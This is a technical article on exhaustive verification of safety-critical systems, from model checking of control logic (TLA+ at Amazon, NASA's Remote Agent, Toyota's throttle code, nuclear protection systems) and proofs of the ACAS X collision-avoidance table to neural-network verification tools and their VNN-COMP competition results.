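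The engineer who designed these algorithms had already tested them on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and in long stress tests on real hardware. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then spent a couple of weeks describing the design in TLA+, a mathematical specification language, and ran its model checker on a cluster of ten machines.

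The model checker found a bug that could lose data after a particular series of failures and recovery steps, interleaved with other processing. The shortest example had 35 steps. The bug had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing, and the engineer was convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found it. The model checker later found two other serious bugs in different algorithms. He fixed all three and checked the corrected design. It isn't clear whether he found the first bug before or after the launch.

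Amazon's engineers say they have seen many combinations at least as complicated as this 35-step sequence, which is believable given the scale of their services. Another of Amazon's storage services was already handling 1.1 million requests a second in 2013. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about every 15 minutes.

### Remote Agent

A model checker can also find a fault in one part of a system while the same fault remains in another. This happened with Remote Agent, NASA software that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities without step-by-step instructions from Earth. In 1997, while the software was still in development, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center translated one part of it by hand into a model for Spin, a model checker designed for software with several tasks running at once. They found five errors in how the tasks interacted, which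 the programmers believed testing would not have found.

In one of the errors, a task checked whether some event had happened and, if it hadn't, paused until a signal arrived. If the event happened after the check but before the pause, the signal came too early to have any effect. The task then paused and could wait forever.

NASA flew Remote Agent on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. During the experiment, the software stopped making progress and failed to switch off the engine as planned. The cause was the same kind of gap, in a part of the code that Havelund's team had not modelled, and testing had never exposed it. After the failure, a team at Ames applied model checking to the suspect code and quickly found the error.

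The first analysis was therefore right about the code it covered. In hindsight, the programmers could have searched the rest of the software for the same mistake. NASA engineers later used Spin on several critical parts of the Curiosity rover's software, including the logic that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at start-up. They removed several weaknesses before launch.

### Toyota's throttle software

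Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. From 2002, Toyota's Camry had an electronic throttle, in which software reads the accelerator pedal and sets the valve that lets air into the engine. The US road safety regulator asked NASA to find out whether this system could have caused the acceleration.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) put the rate of reports at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year. If software caused the reported events, the trigger was far too rare for ordinary testing to find.

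The software team concentrated on the 2005 Camry and worked from April to August 2010, with access to more than 280,000 lines of source code. They scanned it for common programming mistakes with three tools, simulated the throttle functions, and calculated how long the tasks could take to run. They also used Spin, but only on the modules they judged most likely to cause unintended acceleration. Those modules handled the pedal and other sensor inputs and the output to the throttle motor, according to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*.

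Spin produced counterexamples, but NASA judged that all of them needed unrealistic timing delays and that none could be tied to unintended acceleration. In Japanese slides on the investigation, Mase (2011) lists the results for the six pieces of logic that the team checked. Three had no problems, and two had problems that the team judged could not occur in practice. The team could not analyse the sixth because its environment was difficult to model.

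The search was therefore exhaustive only for some models of selected modules. For the rest of the software, NASA relied on code scans, simulation and tests, which can all miss a rare sequence. Dismissing a counterexample as unrealistic also depends on the kind of human judgement that exhaustive analysis is meant to replace, although the team had far more information than a designer who simply says "that can't happen".

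NASA found no software path to a large unintended throttle opening, but said that this did not prove there wasn't one. It also concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause, based partly on evidence from outside the code. Complaints had not risen consistently across Toyota's models when the electronic throttle was introduced, but they had risen with publicity. Known problems with floor mats and sticking pedals explained some of the reports. However, NASA also found that two specific electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a pressed pedal. One pedal from a complainant's car contained a tiny whisker of tin that had caused a partial short circuit, which could have been the first of the two faults, but the warranty data showed no sign that such faults were common.

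Critics complained that the regulator had made it very hard for outside experts to see how NASA had reached its conclusions. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash involving a 2005 Camry. A software expert for the plaintiffs had also studied the source code, and he concluded that it contained bugs that could cause unintended acceleration and that its fail-safes were defective. He was concerned that a random hardware glitch could activate a software bug and that the fail-safes would not catch the result. Toyota denied that its electronics were at fault.

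The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a search for logic errors in correctly running software can find nothing even if corrupted memory would make the same software fail. The verdict doesn't settle the technical question, because a jury decides what is more likely than not, and the 2005 Camry's data recorder stored nothing from before a crash. Without a recording of what the throttle software did, the experts could argue only about what it was capable of doing.

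## Where does exhaustive analysis fail?

NASA's search of Toyota's throttle software was only partly exhaustive, and analyses of other systems have limits too. A system may have too many states to check, or it may operate in a continuous world whose states can't all be listed. Its hardware may do something that the model leaves out. The tool also checks only the properties that someone thought to specify.

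### Too many states

A system with n on/off variables has 2^n conceivable states, so every added variable doubles the number. Three switches and three memories gave 64 states. A counter with 1,000 possible values multiplies the total by 1,000. Engineers call this growth state space explosion. A system with 300 on/off variables has about 2 × 10^90 conceivable states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

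VTT's timings showed that the number of reachable states alone does not determine whether a check is feasible. Its model of the logic with the oscillating CLOSE output had 2.6 × 10^61 reachable states, about as many as 204 independent on/off variables would give. Pakonen reports that VTT found the fault with bounded model checking. The solver needed only a formula covering the six cycles that the forbidden on-off pattern takes. Such a formula grows in proportion to the number of cycles, but solving it can take exponentially long in the worst case.

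How the variables depend on each other matters more than how many there are. If 204 switches never affect one another, every setting is reachable, and a decision diagram can represent the whole set without testing any of the switches. By contrast, the diagram for the middle bits of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers being multiplied, whatever order it tests the variables in. A controller that multiplies two sensor readings can therefore be harder to check than one with far more states.

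A bounded search also cannot rule out failures that take more steps than its limit. In another of Pakonen's examples, a function should switch itself off after 30 minutes. If its start condition returns just as the 30 minutes run out, a five-minute pulse blocks the signal that would reset the memory, and the function stays on. With one-second cycles, this failure is about 1,800 steps from the start, so a search limited to 20 steps would miss it. A full search can easily handle this model, which has only 13 blocks and 360,000 reachable states.

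Analysts can shorten long delays in a model to save computing time. *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2019) includes an example timer that counts only two cycles, and a cycle does not stand for any fixed length of time. The paper describes this as a limitation. A model that distorts the lengths of delays could miss a fault that depends on one delay ending just before another.

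Another way to handle a large system is to split it into parts and verify each separately. If three parts have 10^10 reachable states each, checking them one at a time means covering 3 × 10^10 states, while the combined system could have up to 10^30. But each part depends on the others. FBK's *OCRA Language User Guide*, the manual for a tool that supports this method, describes the usual solution, which is to give each part a contract. A contract consists of an assumption about the part's surroundings and a guarantee that the part must meet when the assumption holds.

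For example, suppose a reactor shuts down when at least two of three subsystems demand it. The contract for this voting logic could assume that at most one subsystem is disconnected, and guarantee a shutdown whenever all the connected subsystems demand one. The contract for the switch logic guarantees that at most one subsystem is disconnected. The analyst checks each part against its own contract, then checks that the switch logic's guarantee implies the voting logic's assumption, without having to search the combined model. The faulty switch logic would fail its check, so the argument for the whole system would fail too, even though the voting logic would still pass.

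Pakonen (2024) tried this in *Compositional Verification of Nuclear Safety I&C Systems with OCRA* on three older systems at the Olkiluoto plant that were about to be replaced with mostly software-based logic. He reports in his thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics*, that the newer techniques it explores have already uncovered faults in logic that had seemed too complex to check. But somebody has to write the contracts, and if a guarantee is too weak to support the next part's assumption, the proof fails even when the system is correct.

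### Continuous motion

Two aircraft have infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so a tool can't list them all. This was the problem in analyzing ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. ACAS X advises pilots on how fast to climb or descend, but never tells them to turn. It aims to keep two aircraft from passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which is called a near mid-air collision.

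ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores that the developers computed in advance. Their optimisation penalised near mid-air collisions heavily and disturbing the pilot slightly. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation, interpolates between the nearest stored situations, and picks the advisory with the highest score. The table defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in five dimensions. Researchers have since trained neural networks to replace tables of this kind.

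In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) avoided analysing the table directly. They first proved where each advisory is safe, without using the table, and then compared the table's advice with the result.

Suppose the advisory is to climb at a rate of u or more. Measure heights and vertical speeds relative to the other aircraft, the intruder. If the pilot's aircraft starts with vertical speed v and accelerates upwards at the lowest permitted rate, a, its height gain y after t seconds is:

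y(t) = vt + at²/2 until it reaches the advised rate, and y(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that

A pilot who follows the advice is always at or above this path. If the intruder starts at a horizontal distance r and a height h above the pilot's aircraft, and the two are closing at speed c, the advisory is safe if at every moment t:

|r − ct| > 500 or y(t) − h > 100

So the aircraft must be more than 500 feet apart horizontally, or the pilot must already be more than 100 feet above the intruder. For example, two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing head-on at 1,000 feet per second. One pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). In the model, she accelerates upwards at a minimum of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. At that minimum acceleration, she reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet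 after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft start more than about 6,100 feet apart. If she stays level for five seconds before reacting, they need about 11,100 feet.

The team used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved that if every advisory satisfies the safety condition when ACAS X issues it, no near mid-air collision can occur in the model, however the pilot chooses to comply. They also rewrote the condition as inequalities without the time variable t, so checking one table entry takes only simple arithmetic, even though the result covers all future times.

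The proof depends on several assumptions:

- ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.
- Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and the intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within a set delay, with at least a set acceleration, and continues to comply.
- The intruder has no collision avoidance system of its own.

Jeannin and colleagues compared all 648,591,384,375 combinations of stored values with the safe regions. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another available advisory passed. Counterexamples made up 2.4% of the combinations when the pilot responded immediately and 2.3% when the pilot responded after three seconds. The remaining combinations included some in which no advisory passed, such as when two aircraft were already too close to avoid each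 other, so not all of them were safe.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet above and 4,000 feet away horizontally, descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. If neither pilot changed course, the aircraft would reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart. But the table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they pass with 67 feet of vertical separation. Inspection of the table showed that a major cause was its inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then set out to improve.

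Most of the roughly 15 billion counterexamples are less alarming. The 2015 proof required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X often waits before giving disruptive advice and can strengthen or reverse an advisory later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore also accepted an advisory if a later one could still correct it. They tested 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14% of the points.

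The remaining cases are more worrying because a later advisory may come too late. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and descending faster. They are 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and can't follow a second advisory until two seconds after that, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent will prevent a near mid-air collision, although an immediate instruction to climb would have. The team passed such cases to the developers to use in stress tests.

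Even the comparison of 648 billion points was, in the team's words, a "(thorough) test" of the table and not a verification, because aircraft are usually between the stored points. Interpolation can produce advice there that neither neighbouring point would give. Suppose advisories A, B and C score 10, 0 and 8 at one point, and 0, 10 and 8 at the next. A scores highest at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 8, so C is chosen. The 2015 paper outlines a way to close this gap by proving that no unsafe advisory can score highest anywhere in a region and, if the proof fails, splitting the region into smaller ones.

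Later work relaxed the assumption that the intruder holds its course. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game in which each pilot makes independent decisions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if the intruder stays within set limits. These limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. However, the proof doesn't show that the ACAS X table would choose the safe manoeuvre.

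### The model is not the machine

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command from the pilots. Eighteen passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the airline identified one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs) as faulty and replaced it. These computers control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

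Airbus's investigation found that the ELAC B hardware was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. Airbus said that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. On 28 November, European and US regulators issued emergency orders. The European order required airlines to replace or modify affected computers before the next flight. The fix was to go back to the previous software version, L103+, and the action covered about 6,000 aircraft.

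The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been more cautious about the cause. In November 2025 it said that the aircraft had descended uncontrolled for four to five seconds, probably during a switch between ELACs, before the autopilot corrected it. In its preliminary report in January 2026, the NTSB said that the aircraft had lost about 100 feet in smooth air. The investigation was still open when the software safety engineer Dewi Daniels wrote about the event in May 2026.

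Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how a software update could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory or in the processor. Aircraft designers protect against this mainly by having several channels perform the same calculation and compare results, but software can add protection. On the Airbus A380's landing gear system, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data so that the program could detect and restore a corrupted copy. He suspects that the L104 update added a function that the other channels didn't cross-check and that had too little software protection, but he presents this as a guess.

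The L104 event illustrates what a proof about control logic can leave out. It is not evidence that model checking failed, because nobody has said publicly whether engineers had model-checked L104. The induction proof for the better repair of the three-switch design assumes that a memory changes only when the rules change it. If a particle flips memory 2 while memory 1 is on, two subsystems are out at once. The rules would correct the error in the next cycle if exactly one switch were on, but would preserve it if two or more were on.

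Engineers can add such events to the model, but this increases the number of states. In *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking*, Pakonen and Buzhinsky (2019) added hardware failures to a model of a partly fictional reactor protection system with four redundant divisions. Even without failures, the model had 7.3 × 10^31 reachable states. Earlier attempts to include failures had made the analysis impractically slow, so Pakonen and Buzhinsky looked for a simpler way to represent failures.

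Since the divisions are identical, the model represented only one in full and allowed failures in one other. At any moment, signals from the failing division could take arbitrary values, with or without a warning that they were faulty. This covers a wide range of breakdowns without the analyst having to describe each one. Including failures raised the time to check one set of properties from 3 seconds to 38, and another from 3 seconds to 7. VTT later used this method to add failures to its 13 industrial models.

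When Pakonen and Buzhinsky modeled communication delays by letting messages between computers arrive a few cycles late, the full searches failed to check any of the properties within eight hours. A bounded search of 20 steps took about two minutes, but it couldn't check whether outputs might freeze permanently. Buzhinsky and Pakonen then extended the approach to three connected protection systems, using symmetry to remove parts of the model that could not affect the property.

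The method checks whether the healthy divisions still work correctly, but not what the failed division's voting computer sends out. That is reasonable when the aim is to show that the other divisions can still shut down a reactor. The method would suit a flight control computer less well, because a wrong command to the elevators can injure people before another computer takes over.

### The property nobody wrote

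Exhaustive analysis could miss a failure that no property forbids, even if the model included every hardware fault. Pakonen gives an example in which an input signal has no effect because it starts a pulse that lasts exactly five seconds, and the next block responds only to pulses longer than five seconds. An engineer who had written properties only for the other inputs would see every property pass.

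General checks, such as the "possible reset" property, can catch some of these faults without anyone imagining the failure first. In another of Pakonen's examples, checking this property revealed that an operator who rapidly alternated between two commands could leave a DONE signal stuck on forever. Pakonen also found that three simple forms of property revealed 31 of the 66 issues VTT discovered in the nuclear projects: "whenever p, also q", "whenever p and then q, r follows" and "never p". Analysts can use these forms as a checklist, but they still have to decide what p, q and r should be.

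A written property may also pass for the wrong reason. For example, the three-switch controller satisfies "whenever all the switches are off and memory 1 is on, an alarm sounds". It has no alarm, but it passes because its switches are never all off while memory 1 is on. Analysts can catch this by checking separately that the situation in the first half of the property can occur.

Software that has been proved correct can still contain bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct with theorem provers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the protocols to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the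 specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The proofs had relied on assumptions about these parts that turned out to be false.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they generated random programs and looked for compilers that translated them incorrectly. They tested CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct, and found errors in its unverified front end. They also found a problem caused by its description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, though every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages. By early 2011, they had tested the version then under development for about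 six years of processor time without finding a wrong translation.

So the proven properties held, and the proofs left testers a much smaller area to search. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

Language models could reduce the work of writing specifications, but they also introduce errors. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tested language models on 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. With one attempt per task, the best general-purpose model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of the tasks and a valid proof for fewer than 5%. The tasks were small programs, not industrial controllers, and the models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

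The lower success rate for proofs is the less dangerous problem, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. Lean doesn't check whether a specification expresses what the engineer wanted, so a correct proof of the wrong property looks like success. An engineer can test a drafted property by checking it against a design with a known fault. If the language model's version of "the three subsystems are never all disconnected" passes on the original three-switch design, the model wrote the property incorrectly.

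## Can a neural network be searched exhaustively?

A trained network has no explicit rules, but it is a fixed mathematical function. A neural network verification tool can therefore try to prove that a property of the network's output holds for every input in a given region. The tool either proves the property, finds a counterexample (here, a single input), or runs out of time.

### What there is to search

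The three-switch controller had memories, so the model checker had to search sequences of events. A feedforward network, the simplest kind, has no memory, so its output depends only on the current input and the search only has to cover individual inputs. There are still too many to try one by one. A network that takes five 32-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10^48.

Much of the work on verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If we know which units are active, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and standard algorithms can quickly find the largest value of such a sum over a region. A tool could therefore search the patterns of active and inactive units instead of the inputs. But a network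 with 300 units has 2^300 conceivable patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

Most of these patterns can't occur if the network has few inputs. Suppose it has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. Each unit in the first layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, and 50 flat boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Each later layer can divide every existing piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones, so six layers allow at most about 1.8 × 10^38 patterns. That is far below 2^300 but still far too many to list. This limit doesn't help with images, which have thousands of inputs, because a layer of 50 units with 50 or more inputs can produce all 2^50 of its patterns.

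A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how a tool can prove a property without listing inputs. Let its output be:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

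Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that y is never more than 2.5.

The quickest method works out the range of each part separately. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs at most 2. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs at most 1. Adding these gives y ≤ 3, which isn't good enough. The bound is too high because the first unit reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and the second reaches 1 only when x2 is 0.

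The next step is to split the problem according to whether the second unit is active. The first unit needs no split, because x1 + x2 is never negative.

- If the second unit is active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If it is inactive, y = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2.

Each of the infinitely many inputs falls into one of these two cases, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. The proof depends on keeping the formulas, because they let x2 cancel out in the first case. A tool that kept only the two ranges would get an upper bound of 3.

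### Bounding and splitting

Splitting is expensive, because k splits can produce up to 2^k cases. Tools therefore try to get more out of each case by replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. For the second unit in the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so its output is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Substituting this into the formula for y gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. This bound is just low enough to prove the property without any splitting.

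If the limit were 2.2, the same bound would be inconclusive and the tool would have to split. If the limit were 1.8, the property would be false, and the bound would help to find a counterexample. The bound is highest where both inputs are 1, and the network's output there is 2, which exceeds the limit.

Most current tools combine these steps in a method called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a bound on the output over the region.
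2. If the bound satisfies the property, this region needs no more work.
3. Otherwise, run the network on some promising inputs. If one violates the property, return it.
4. If none does, split the region in two and repeat the process for each part.

A tool can split on whether a unit is active, as in the example, or divide the range of an input. Splitting on units always ends, because once the state of every unit is fixed, the problem is linear and the tool can solve it exactly. Dividing input ranges works well when the network has few inputs.

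Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes α to make the final bound as tight as possible, and it computes bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor. More elaborate bounds take more computation. In *(DNN)^2*, Rosen (2026) proposes an approximation to a formulation that gives the exact answer but is too hard to solve at scale. In his experiments, the approximation often matched the exact answer.

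### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises on turns. Its table of scores took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network.

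Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests can't rule out a bad advisory at an untested point. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to check the networks for every input in chosen regions. At the time, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

The Reluplex tool extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear constraints. It starts with values that break some of the constraints, including the rule that a ReLU's output must match its input, and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

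The team checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time | 4.6 days |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 | 23 hours |
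| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | The 1 network tested ran out of time | |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

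The 35 failures of the second property were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. As with VTT's counterexamples, someone had to decide whether the network or the property was wrong. The last failure in the table was a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team said retraining would address it.

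None of these results proves that two aircraft won't collide. The properties concern single pieces of advice, and a collision depends on how the aircraft move as the advice changes.

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such a property is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the condition "a or b or c" becomes:

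1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. For "not a", the network uses 1 − a. A puzzle with 20 such conditions becomes a network that adds up 20 of these outputs, with extra units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The total can reach 20 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So a method that could quickly verify every ReLU network could also quickly solve every problem that engineers now give to a SAT solver.

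### What current tools can solve

Neural network verification has progressed considerably since 2017. Developers compare their tools at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for seven tools on 25 sets of queries.

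One set contains the ten ACAS Xu properties, with the first four now applied to all 45 networks, for 186 queries in total. Three tools solved every query within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Some of these queries had taken days in the original work. Faster hardware accounts for part of the speedup, but the rest is still large. MathWorks has since published a software tutorial on checking these networks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

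The table gives the 2025 results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on seven of the sets. Parameters are the weights and other numbers set in training.

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety functions for small control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
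| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Image classification, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classification, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Image classification with VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify, just as the number of states was for control logic. The tool solved every query on the largest network, VGG-16, but left more than a third unsolved on transformers with under 80,000 parameters. No other tool solved all 12 queries on the smallest networks, which are in the first row. Those queries concern properties that have to hold over the control system's entire range of states, whereas the VGG-16 queries concern changes to individual photos, some of them to a single pixel.

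Katz and colleagues had already found that a proof can take much longer over a larger region. They checked whether an ACAS Xu network would give the same advice if each input moved by up to δ from its value at a chosen point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1. In a small region, most units stay active or stay inactive throughout, so few need to be split into separate cases.

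The unsolved queries in the table may make the tools look weaker than they are on typical images. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the query sets, and for the two larger classification tasks and the transformers it removed queries that a simple bounding method could prove. The overall winner also fails to solve some queries that its competitors can. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, found that the leading tools often solved different queries, so it makes sense for an engineer with one difficult network to try several.

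### Rounding and wrong answers

The proof by hand treated every number as exact. A real processor rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors add up a unit's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

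In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, which they hadn't encountered in earlier years. They scored the competition twice, first requiring a counterexample to violate the property on their own machine with no tolerance, and then allowing a discrepancy of one millionth.

In the main part of the competition, 62 answers were wrong under the exact rule and 495 under the looser one. Both totals include claims of a counterexample that weren't backed by a valid one. Most of the wrong answers came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, so its "proofs" are informed guesses. For the other six tools, the total rose from 7 under the exact rule to 58 under the looser one.

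One tool, NNV, came first on the 100-category image task under the exact rule, with 190 properties reported as proved. Under the looser rule, 19 of those proofs were wrong and NNV came last. The errors may come from a statistical method in NNV that gives only probabilistic guarantees, but this explanation isn't in the competition report.

Another set of queries tests the tools themselves. It uses a network trained to have hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find, so every property in the set is false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though it may have had an advantage because its team created the set. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18 as proved. The exact rule gave both tools points for these false proofs.

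α,β-CROWN had no recorded wrong answers under either rule. That is good evidence in its favour, but for most queries nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the hardest queries, there may be no other tool that can.

The problem persists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes results for 11 tools on a network that reads handwritten digits distorted by slanting. Six tools solved all 72 queries, but the organisers penalised two others, one for 7 answers and the other for 8.

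One remedy is for the tool to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it, as Lean does for mathematics. These proofs can be very long. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) cut their size by 37% to 82% by removing unnecessary steps, which added 7% to 20% to the verification time. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

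A proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't cover a network that rounds, even if the proof has been checked. An engineer can solve this by proving the property with a margin larger than any rounding error. In the hand-worked example, the largest output is 2 and the limit is 2.5, so rounding errors of a millionth don't matter, but they might if the limit were exactly 2. PyRAT's developers say that the verifier's bounds allow for rounding, whereas Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's bounds did not guarantee a correct result. The three-switch proof doesn't have this problem because on/off values don't need rounding.

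### What counts as misreading a road scene?

The ACAS Xu properties can be written because each input is a physical quantity. For example, "the intruder is directly ahead" translates into a range of angles and distances. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, proposed a network for the competition that also has properties of this kind. The network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some properties require the estimate to fall within its expected range when the readings are within theirs, and others require it to move in the right direction when the readings change.

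A driving system's network should detect a pedestrian whenever there is one in the road. To check this property, the tool needs a mathematical description of every camera image that contains a pedestrian in the road. Nobody knows how to write one, which is why engineers trained a network to recognise pedestrians in the first place.

Researchers usually settle for proving local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to a known image. In the transformer queries, each image has 3,072 colour values, and each value can change by up to 1/255 of its full range, which is one step up or down in an ordinary image file. A proof then covers up to 3^3,072 image files, or about 10^1,466. That is too many to test, though they would all look the same to a person. The proof does not cover much larger changes, such as adding fog or hiding half of a pedestrian behind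 a van.

Even these modest properties can fail. The traffic sign queries used nine photos and allowed each colour value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 combinations and did not prove the property for either of the other two. At least seven of the nine photos therefore have a counterexample in which no colour value changes by more than one step. These networks use only +1 and −1 as weights to save memory and power, so they may be more fragile than most.

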